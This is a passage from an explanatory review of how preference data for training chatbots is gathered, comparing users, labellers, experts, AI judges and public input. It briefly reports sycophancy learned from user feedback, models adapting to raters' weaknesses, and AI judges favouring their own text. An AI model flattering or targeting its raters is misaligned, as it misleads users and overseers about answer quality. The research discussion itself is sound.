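| They rate before the consequences | Yes, but they may learn of them later | Yes, and they usually never learn of them |
| The model adapts to their weaknesses | Possible if it knows something about them | Mostly limited to weaknesses that many labellers share |

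The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had no personal stake in the answers and earned more for judging correctly, yet they approved many wrong answers. If they did so because they lacked time or information, replacing users with labellers helps only if the labellers get more of both.

The evidence on flattery is less clear. People who read about someone else's conflict also rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher, so people can prefer flattery even when the conflict is not their own. However, Cheng and colleagues had asked them to take the writer's point of view, which a labeller told to put truthfulness first might not do. Nobody in the experiments rated the answers as a neutral judge. The GPT-4o episode does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI did not say whose judgements were used for the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy down.

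Labellers have a clearer advantage on targeting, because a model normally knows nothing about the labeller who will rate its answer and so can only learn tricks that work on labellers in general. Williams and colleagues point out that labellers who hold the conversation themselves, as in Anthropic's early work, are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them. A model can therefore target raters who have no personal stake, as long as it can recognise what kind of person will do the rating.

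Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they think there is only weak evidence that ordinary training on annotators' feedback does the same.

Users with a stake in an answer also see what comes of it, which a labeller cannot learn through skill alone. A housing lawyer may be able to judge the tenant's email well, but will not find out whether the landlord repaired the boiler or took offence unless the tenant tells them.

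## Experts and AI models as judges

A housing lawyer can spot a legal mistake in the tenant's email that neither the tenant nor an ordinary labeller would notice. Developers pay for such experts when answers become too hard for most people to check. They also use language models as raters, which are cheaper and faster than people. But whether the rater is a lawyer or a model, only the tenant knows what they had in mind.

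### Specialists as raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. The prompts came from real users' conversations, but over 6,400 other people in 77 countries and regions rated the answers. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers about science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Three to five people rated each pair and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could look up facts online but not use a language model.

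The raters' agreement was 0.89 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But the researchers had removed much of the disagreement before measuring it. They discarded a pair of answers if any rater thought neither was valid. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five programmers rate a pair −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3 on the project's scale, which runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The filter would remove the last two ratings and record a clear win for the first answer, although two of the five programmers preferred the second. If those two understood the user best, the filter would have removed the most useful ratings.

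Raters of general questions, who needed no special qualification, agreed with each other about as closely (0.896) as the scientists (0.894) and the programmers (0.897) did. Expertise may still have made the verdicts more accurate, but these figures measure only agreement.

The instructions also included standards that a user might not share. NVIDIA asked the programmers to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Both matter to a team that will maintain a program for years, but may not matter to someone who will delete the script after renaming 200 holiday photos.

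### Professionals who write the tasks and the criteria

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote the tasks and judged the results. OpenAI recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn real work into tasks for AI models. Reviewers checked that someone else in the same occupation could complete each task from the information provided. Other professionals in that occupation then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

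These professionals considered 89% of the tasks well specified and only 8% underspecified. By contrast, Malaviya and colleagues sorted benchmark queries using language models, which classified over half as needing more context. GDPval therefore tests how well one professional can stand in for another when the person setting the task has written down nearly everything that matters.

Even then, agreement between the professionals was only 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it as

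$$\text{agreement} = E\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big]$$

where H₁ and H₂ are two people's verdicts on the same piece of work, each 1 if the person prefers the model's version, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. A win and a tie count as half an agreement, so two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56%. Missing context can hardly explain most of the disagreement, given how carefully the reviewers had checked the tasks. The graders also considered structure, style and appearance, on which competent colleagues often differ.

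According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics, or lists of criteria, for judging the answers. A language model can then check an answer against such criteria. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might award 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, but deduct 4 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the dose, but doesn't ask about the pain, would score 1 out of 8.

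A rubric lets a few hundred physicians influence the scores of any number of answers. It can also reward behaviour that users undervalue. The survey reports that models did not reliably ask for missing information on HealthBench, whereas Meta found that users of its chatbots often ignored useful clarifying questions when they clicked thumbs-up. But a rubric contains what a physician thinks the person should hear. If someone has already seen a doctor and only wants a word in the letter explained, a long answer may score higher even though a short one would help more.

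### Professionals and the people they serve

Students who receive AI comments on their own essays are nearly in the position of people who set the AI's task. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) compared teachers' ratings of such comments with the likes and dislikes of students learning English. Both groups mostly approved of the comments, but students were not noticeably more likely to like the ones that teachers rated highly. Weak measurement may partly explain this, because the teachers often disagreed with each other, and the few students who clicked like or dislike were the most engaged. A student with a deadline may also want a correction that fixes the sentence, even if a teacher would prefer one that teaches a rule.

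Patients can approve of medical answers that could harm them. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 100 questions from a German website where patients consult physicians. Three specialists rated each answer, and 64 patients also rated answers. Sixteen of the answers struck at least one specialist as potentially harmful. The specialists rated the usefulness of these answers at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.59 for the rest, while patients rated both groups about equally. Recognising the danger in one answer required knowing that gallstones larger than three centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer.

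The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the specialists who flagged the answers also rated them. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists saw any potential harm. If that specialist alone took off two points, the average of the three would fall by 0.67, about the size of the gap. The other two may have rated the answers much as patients did. The patients were also judging answers to other people's questions.

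Patients can notice differences that specialists don't. *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers by GPT-4o and by gastroenterologists to 30 questions that patients and specialists often raise. For questions about treatment, a panel of five other gastroenterologists found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or readability. Ten patients with the disease gave the doctors' answers 4.54 out of 5 and GPT-4o's 4.21, and their comments praised the doctors for being brief and to the point. This result could be due to chance, because there were so few patients and the study tested three kinds of question separately. Still, length was also the most common reason annotators disagreed about ordinary chatbot answers.

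Some apparent conflicts between experts and laypeople arise because researchers ask them different questions, so both groups can be right about the same answer. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' written answers a perfect 5 for accuracy, while patients gave them between 2.1 and 2.5 for trust, comprehension and emotional tone. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a possible trade-off. Ten laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand the more accurate and complete five physicians considered them. Gemini's answers fit this pattern less well, since laypeople placed more trust in the ones that physicians considered more accurate.

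A favourable rating also may not mean that the rater would choose to rely on the model. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated language models' answers above therapists' but still strongly preferred to seek help from a human therapist.

The two groups can also agree. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and physicians both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first most often and Google Search last. But the five physicians agreed poorly about individual answers. The reliability of a single physician's rating was 0.109, where 1 would mean that all physicians gave the same ratings. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over n raters:

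$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.109, the average of five physicians' ratings has a reliability of 0.38, and a reliability of 0.8 would take about 33. So when one expert and one patient disagree about an answer, another expert might well have agreed with the patient.

### How an AI model takes the rater's place

A developer can replace a labeller with an AI judge by giving a language model the prompt, two answers and a written principle, such as "choose the more honest answer". The model's choices become preference data for training the reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, using AI feedback to make its model less harmful while people continued to rate helpfulness. In 2023 Google researchers tested AI feedback on other tasks, including summarisation, under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

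Public datasets soon used AI judges too. Wang and colleagues note that UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although these companies had the strongest models. Wang and colleagues had a reason to stress this, because they were promoting a dataset of human ratings. But the companies probably wouldn't pay specialists if AI judges were as good at everything.

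Like any outside rater, an AI judge sees only the text it receives. It cannot tell from a principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" whether the tenant cares more about brevity or about keeping her dates. It has to guess, and one model's guess can affect millions of ratings.

Human labellers at least guess differently from one another. In the earlier report example, 70% of users wanted a plain summary and labellers guessed this only 40% of the time, yet 46% of users got the kind they wanted when the drift penalty was strong (β = 1). An AI judge that always assumed the readers were specialists would choose the technical summary every time. The gap between the two scores would keep growing during training, and the share of satisfied users would fall towards 30%, even with that penalty. If the judge always assumed that readers wanted plain language, the share would rise towards 70%,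 above the 58% reached with task-definers' own ratings at the same penalty.

An AI judge increases both the harm from guessing wrongly what a user meant and the benefit from guessing correctly. A developer who finds a mistake can change the judge's instructions and have it rate everything again, which would be slow and expensive with people. The developer can also train on the judge's estimated probability that each answer is better, instead of its final choice. This preserves some of the judge's uncertainty about what the user meant, if the probabilities are realistic.

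### When AI judges agree with people

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews studies in which strong AI judges matched people's preferences in general chat over 80% of the time. It also reports that the order of the answers can affect a judge's choice and that judges tend to prefer their own text or text that resembles it. In one study, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. In another, a panel of small judges from different model families followed human ratings better than one large judge did.

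On GDPval, a grader based on GPT-5 reached 66% agreement with the professionals, five points less than they reached with each other. Its agreement was lower on work by strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to models' preference for their own output. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the professionals also agreed less about the stronger models, whose work was harder to tell from a person's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used AI judges on GDPval tasks and gave them the rubrics. Three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases, though some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes.

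An AI judge can also reach the same verdict as an expert for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) studied whether medical answers left out information that patients needed, and compared the omissions an AI judge found with those clinicians found. Suppose both call an answer incomplete, the clinician because it omits a warning sign and the AI judge because it omits a definition. Their verdicts match, but a model trained on the AI judge's ratings may learn to add definitions.

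Telling an AI judge to act as an expert does not reliably make it agree with experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which tested older models, this instruction slightly improved a model's agreement with dietitians and mental health specialists on some criteria, but noticeably reduced its agreement with the mental health specialists on clarity.

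### Judging on behalf of one person

If an AI judge goes wrong because it lacks information about the user, a developer could give it a description of that user. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this approach with four models. Each model was given facts about a real person, such as age, location or personality, along with a question and two responses, and had to say which response that person had chosen. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 72.5% across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

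| What GPT-4 had to predict | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which response fits a personal detail, such as a love of the outdoors | 95% |
| Which chatbot answer a participant in PRISM preferred | 73% |
| How someone answered an opinion survey | 64% |
| How someone reacted to a distressing news story | 59% |

The highest score came from a task closer to reading comprehension than to knowing a person, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. The PRISM result is the most relevant here, because its participants were judging answers to prompts they had written. On that dataset, GPT-4 did as well (73%) with only the least important fact about each person as with the full description, so it was probably choosing the answer that most people would prefer. On the opinion survey, the full description raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

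GPT-4's ratings of its own certainty gave some indication of when it was likely to be right. When it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it predicted 91% of the PRISM choices correctly, compared with 70% of the others. But it was that certain in only about one case in eight. A developer who kept only those predictions would have reliable data about the easy cases but would miss the people whose wishes are hard to guess.

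Later tests report much higher agreement, but with different people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read a user's profile and chose the answer that seemed more personal and useful. An AI judge agreed with their majority verdict 90% of the time. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), an AI judge with a rubric for each user chose the same answer as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. In both tests, the annotators also worked from a written description. The results show that a model can apply such a description much as people do, but they don't show that the description captures what the user wants.

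Better descriptions may come from users' own conversations. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model write a persona from a user's past chats, much as Jin and colleagues did, and then judge new answers on that user's behalf. But more information doesn't always help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a reward model did worse when it was given stored facts.

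### What AI models prefer and what readers vote for

If AI judges share a taste that people don't, training on their ratings will spread it to every user. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (*Too Good to Be Real?*, 2026) looked for such a taste in 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer by votes against other answers to the same question, because answers to popular questions get more votes. They then asked four families of models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity, and scored all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

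To make answers more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real websites, answers with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with more emotional appeal and striking expression tended to get more. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict popularity from these scores. When trained on AI-written answers, it ranked other AI-written answers in nearly the intended order (a correlation of 0.95), but on real answers it did no better than guessing (−0.07).

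AI models were also poor judges of the real answers. When the models ranked them, Claude's ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking by votes, and the correlations for DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama were at or slightly below zero. The researchers' own scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the votes, so the text contained information about popularity that the models' rankings didn't reflect.

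But a vote is a poor measure of whether an answer helped the person who asked. Votes come from passing readers, who may reward a joke or a moving story, and early answers have more time to collect votes. When 100 people compared AI-written answers with matched real ones, they said they would rather endorse the AI's answer 60% of the time, even though they nearly always thought the real one looked more human. Removing overexplained passages raised the figure to 67%, but the margins of error overlap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI judges cannot predict votes than that people dislike the answers those judges prefer. Neither the votes nor the comparisons include the view of the person who asked, who might have wanted the full explanation that other readers skipped.

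### A model's guess against a hurried labeller's

An AI judge can be useful without knowing exactly what users think, as long as it guesses better than the labellers it replaces. Some evidence suggests that AI judges can do this. GPT-4 matched Bing searchers' own labels more often than crowd workers did, and language models guessed chatbot users' motives more accurately than crowd workers. But when Dong and colleagues had three crowd workers predict each person's answers to 300 survey questions from the same description that GPT-4 received, the crowd workers' majority verdict was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

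A model can also read a 30-page contract before rating a summary of it, which a labeller paid to work quickly may not do. It can apply detailed instructions as carefully to its thousandth comparison as to its first. But a developer still needs ratings from at least some of the people who set the tasks to find out which instructions work. Microsoft, for example, chose GPT-4's instructions by testing which version best matched the labels given by the people who did the searches.

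When people who want different things send the same prompt, even a good judge can't tell what each person wants without information about them, perhaps from earlier conversations. A chatbot's developer may be able to give a model that history, but sending it to contracted labellers would expose private messages to strangers.

An AI judge may share the errors of the model in training, even if it guesses better than labellers on average. If both descend from the same system, both may take "make this shorter" to mean "as short as possible". The model will then drop the tenant's dates, and the judge will approve the result. A labeller might also misread the request, but has no particular reason to misread it in the same way as the model.

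## Other people with a stake in the answer

Suppose the tenant gives up on emails and asks the model to write an online review that names her landlord and warns people not to rent from him. She knows what she means better than any labeller or AI judge, but the review also affects the landlord, and people looking for a flat may rely on it. If only her approval counts in training, an unfair review earns as much reward as a fair one if she likes it just as much.

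Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed the user's instruction even when this could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### Whose preferences count

Ouyang and colleagues list four groups with a stake in a model: the organisation that trains it, the customers who build products with it, the people who use those products, and the wider population. They say they are not claiming that their researchers, labellers or customers are the right source of preferences. They also think it is impossible to train one system that suits everyone or makes trade-offs everyone would accept.

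Customers and their users can want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. A letting agency might build a chatbot for its tenants and hope that it will discourage repair requests, while the tenant wants her boiler fixed. Both have a task for the model, so asking whoever set the task does not settle whose rating to use. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business building the product, then the user's, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This order determines which instruction the model should follow, but not whether the agency or the tenant is the better judge of an answer.

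InstructGPT's customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Other developers drew on narrow groups too. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Nearly all used crowdworkers, and at least 13 used their own authors for some of the work.

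### Disagreements the asker can and cannot settle

Suppose 100 people compare two versions of the tenant's review, one with the landlord's name and one without, and split 50–50. Some of those who prefer the version without the name may have skimmed the prompt and assumed that she only wanted to describe the flat. Others may understand her but think that a chatbot shouldn't help to shame a private individual. If all 100 then read a note from her saying that the name matters, and 80 now prefer the version that includes it, 30 people had probably misjudged what she wanted. The remaining 20 may object to the request itself, and a longer note would not answer their objection.

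The tenant can settle a disagreement about what she meant, but she can't decide alone what a chatbot should do to her landlord, because he has interests of his own and the same rule will apply to other people's requests. A rating form with only the question "Which answer is better?" mixes the two disagreements. Asking one question about whether an answer does what she wanted and another about whether a chatbot should give it would keep them separate.

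Many of the annotator disagreements described earlier, such as those about length and format, affect hardly anyone except the person asking. A representative sample of the public has no better claim than the tenant to decide whether her email should be short.

### Coyne's three models of annotation

A developer that asks other people to rate answers needs to know what their ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, raters provide independent evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the authority model, raters represent the population and so have some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not their answer is "correct".

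Each role calls for different raters and different questions. For the tenant's review, they might look like this:

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What to ask about the review | How to combine the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which version best fits company policy? | Usually one verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, such as housing lawyers | Given what you know, are its claims about housing law true? | Usually one verdict |
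| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would most people find it offensive to name him? | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the population | Should a chatbot be able to write this? | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as one starting point |

If 70 out of 100 raters favour the version with the landlord's name, designers who disagree can overrule all 70 under the extension model, because the aim is to reproduce the designers' judgement. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and chose labellers partly for agreeing with them.

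When raters judge a fact, a majority verdict can be more reliable than any one person's. If 11 raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 92% of the time. This advantage can disappear if they share a misunderstanding. If raters are instead giving a community's views and 70% answer "yes", the result to report is the 70% figure, because reporting only "yes" would leave out the 30% who disagree.

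Under the authority model, the vote gives the developer a reason to act even if it thinks the voters are wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. A group can gain it if its members are randomly chosen or representative and the developer agrees to give them this power. Even then, a simple majority may not be fair if the decision mainly affects a minority. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

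The roles also need different quality checks. Testing whether raters agree with the designers makes sense under the extension model but defeats the purpose of the authority model. If a developer recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff, the remaining raters are no longer a cross-section. Coyne also warns that a company might present its raters as independent while keeping control of the results, and so appear to share responsibility for decisions it made alone.

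Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing raters for each. Experts could judge whether a medication dose is correct, a sample of the community could judge what is offensive, and a representative body could decide whether a model should take a position on a disputed election. Designers could choose the model's style, because it is their product. That is reasonable for a default tone, but if the tenant asks for a gentler email, the designers' taste is a poor guide to how gentle she wants it. Her rating fits the evidence model best, because she knows what she wants better than anyone else does.

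If raters answer separate questions, the developer still has to decide how much each answer counts. Coyne points out that a single overall rating also involves such a weighting, though a hidden one.

### Different people prefer different models

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested whether the choice of raters changes which model ranks first. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers to their own messages. They began each conversation by comparing answers from up to four models, then continued with the model they rated highest.

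The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since even random groups of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings.

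The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew the groups from the British and American participants and measured how well the chosen model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a poor model, and groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but suited non-white people less well.

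No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others, though random choice would have given it 25%.

Participants rated answers to their own messages, so nobody had to guess what a stranger meant. They may have rated models differently partly because they asked about different things, but Kirk and colleagues also found differences when the question was the same, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Better guesses about what people mean would not remove such differences. However, when people want different answers in their own conversations, a model that adapts to each person can often give them all what they want.

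PRISM compared existing models and trained no new ones. Those models are now old, and the researchers asked them to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers.

### Raters can only choose from the answers they see

Recruiting a wider range of raters helps less if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One user may want comfort that draws on their faith, while another wants secular advice. If the model offers four secular answers, the religious user's choice among them won't show that they wanted something else.

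The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four possible answers to each. Three answers were designed to vary in their values, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer. Many sets contrasted secular with traditional values, or an emphasis on individual freedom with one on economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. By contrast, the English answers of 21 language models were nearly all secular and focused on individual freedom, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

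That figure depends on how the researchers measured values. GPT-4o classified the models' answers and made some mistakes. The main analysis also left out every case where a person chose Llama's usual answer, which removed some of the evidence that people like what models already write.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at sets of four answers that a model had written independently. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer with traditional values. When the researchers instead told the model to write four answers representing diverse values, 60% of the sets did. Raters who favour traditional values would then have such an answer to choose four times as often.

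To see how this affected training, the researchers used PRISM's prompts to try to teach two Llama models to favour particular values, with GPT-4o choosing the answers that best fitted each value. Models fine-tuned on independently written answers beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make preferences easier to learn, but not that people liked the trained models better.

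The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same answers. But most of these people hadn't written the shared prompts they rated, so some of the differences may come from different guesses about what the asker wanted.

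### Letting the public write the rules

People can also judge the rules for a model's behaviour instead of its individual answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues invited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicate and unsuitable proposals, leaving 275 with 38,252 votes in total.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The researchers had tried to limit that problem. They used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, then ranked each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

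$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

This multiplies together the share of each group, g, that agrees. Suppose one of two groups contains 65% of the participants. If 95% of that group and 60% of the other agree with a rule, it has 83% support overall but scores 0.57. A rule that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second rule would pass.

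The formula protects a group that votes differently from the majority, but only if the software identifies it as a group. It also tends to exclude the most disputed rules, so the process finds common ground more often than it resolves disagreements. The researchers did not ask the public how to balance conflicting rules, and left this to the model.

Anthropic then trained two models by Constitutional AI. The AI judge applied the public's rules for one model and Anthropic's own for the other, and the rest of the training was the same. The two sets of rules shared roughly half their ideas.

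| Test | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher for every political group |

The public's model may have matched political opinions less well because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Raters' helpfulness scores for the two models did not differ significantly. The paper's harmlessness results are hard to interpret because its text and table label the scores differently.

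Only the rules differed, so the experiment is good evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on who writes them. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

OpenAI also sought public input on its Model Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each one. OpenAI had chosen prompts for which people might disagree about the best response. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the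 agreement may come from GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Model Spec. The prompts were also artificial, so no real user could have explained what they meant.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and deferred or rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants or report how the changes affected a trained model. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public preferences while OpenAI kept the authority to decide.

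The company chose not to simply adopt participants' preferences because, it said, participants had judged one conversation at a time and had not necessarily considered effects on society. A persuasive political message can seem harmless to someone ranking four answers, but a chatbot that wrote such messages for millions of people could be used for mass manipulation.

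## Choosing and combining sources of feedback

A developer can use different raters for different jobs, and can often get more accurate ratings from the raters it already has. The simplest way is to ask several of them the same question. If five labellers each pick the answer the writer wanted 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. This could be more accurate than a single rating by the writer, which by the earlier estimate matches their lasting preference about 80% of the time.

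But labellers who read the same prompt rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose one prompt in five has wording that misleads everyone, and each labeller is right on 87.5% of the rest. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 79% of the time. Adding more labellers can't raise this above 80%, because they all get the misleading prompts wrong.

### Giving some raters more weight

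A developer can also count some votes more than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate annotators' reliability with an EM algorithm, much like the one for detecting careless clicks. They assume that every comparison has one true verdict, which may be a tie, and that reliable annotators' votes tend to match it. DPO training then gives each comparison the weight

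$$\tilde{s} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\Big)$$

where H measures how divided the annotators are, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ at 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51.

The researchers trained two small models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with three training methods. Their method improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores compared with counting all votes equally. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama 3's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the stronger Qwen 2.5's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply removing the comparisons in which annotators had little confidence produced about half of Llama 3's gain, raising its win rate to 45.2%.

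Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, learn annotators' reliability while training the language model, which works even if each item has only one label. They assume that an annotator gives the model's predicted label with probability β and otherwise guesses among K categories:

$$P(\text{label}) = \beta\,P_\theta(\text{label}) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

Suppose the model is 95% sure that a comment is a personal attack, and an annotator labels it harmless. If β is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of about 10%, so the model has to change a lot to fit it. If β is 0.2, the probability is 41%, and the label has little effect. On three sets of real crowd labels for attacks, toxicity and film reviews, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers deliberately combined the best and worst annotators, so the gain may be smaller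 in an ordinary workforce.

Researchers can check annotators of comments and film reviews against reference labels. Chatbot answers often have no such labels, and the majority of annotators may have misread the prompt. If four annotators think "Pretend you are a postgresql server" asks for a playful introduction, and a fifth correctly sees that the user wants to practise commands, these methods would tend to treat the fifth as unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving more weight to annotators whose answers stay consistent over time and when the wording or order changes. This does not penalise someone for disagreeing with the others, but an annotator who misreads prompts the same way each time would still score well.

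### Choosing whom to ask

Instead of correcting poor ratings afterwards, a developer can try to send each comparison to a suitable rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, review the usual model, which adds each rater's reliability to the preference formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

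Here β_j is the reliability of rater j and is unrelated to the drift penalty. If one answer scores a point higher than the other, a rater with β_j = 3 prefers it 95% of the time, and a rater with β_j = 1 prefers it 73% of the time. A rater with β_j = 0 chooses at random.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let a rater's reliability depend on the comparison too, since a housing lawyer may be a poor judge of poetry. They tested this with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different area, who compared clips of a simulated robot. When a randomly chosen teacher judged each comparison, the robot's average final score was 259 for walking and 396 for balancing a pole on a cart. When the teacher most reliable for that comparison judged it instead, the scores were 890 and 756. The averages come from only five runs, and the balancing scores varied widely. The algorithm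 was also given the teachers' true reliability, which a developer would have to estimate for real people.

The researchers also found comparisons that no teacher could judge well, because the two clips fell into different areas of expertise. Avoiding these comparisons raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the remaining comparisons were less informative. A chatbot developer faces a similar problem if one answer has a legal mistake and the other has the wrong tone, because the lawyer can judge the mistake and the tenant can judge the tone, but neither can judge the whole comparison well.

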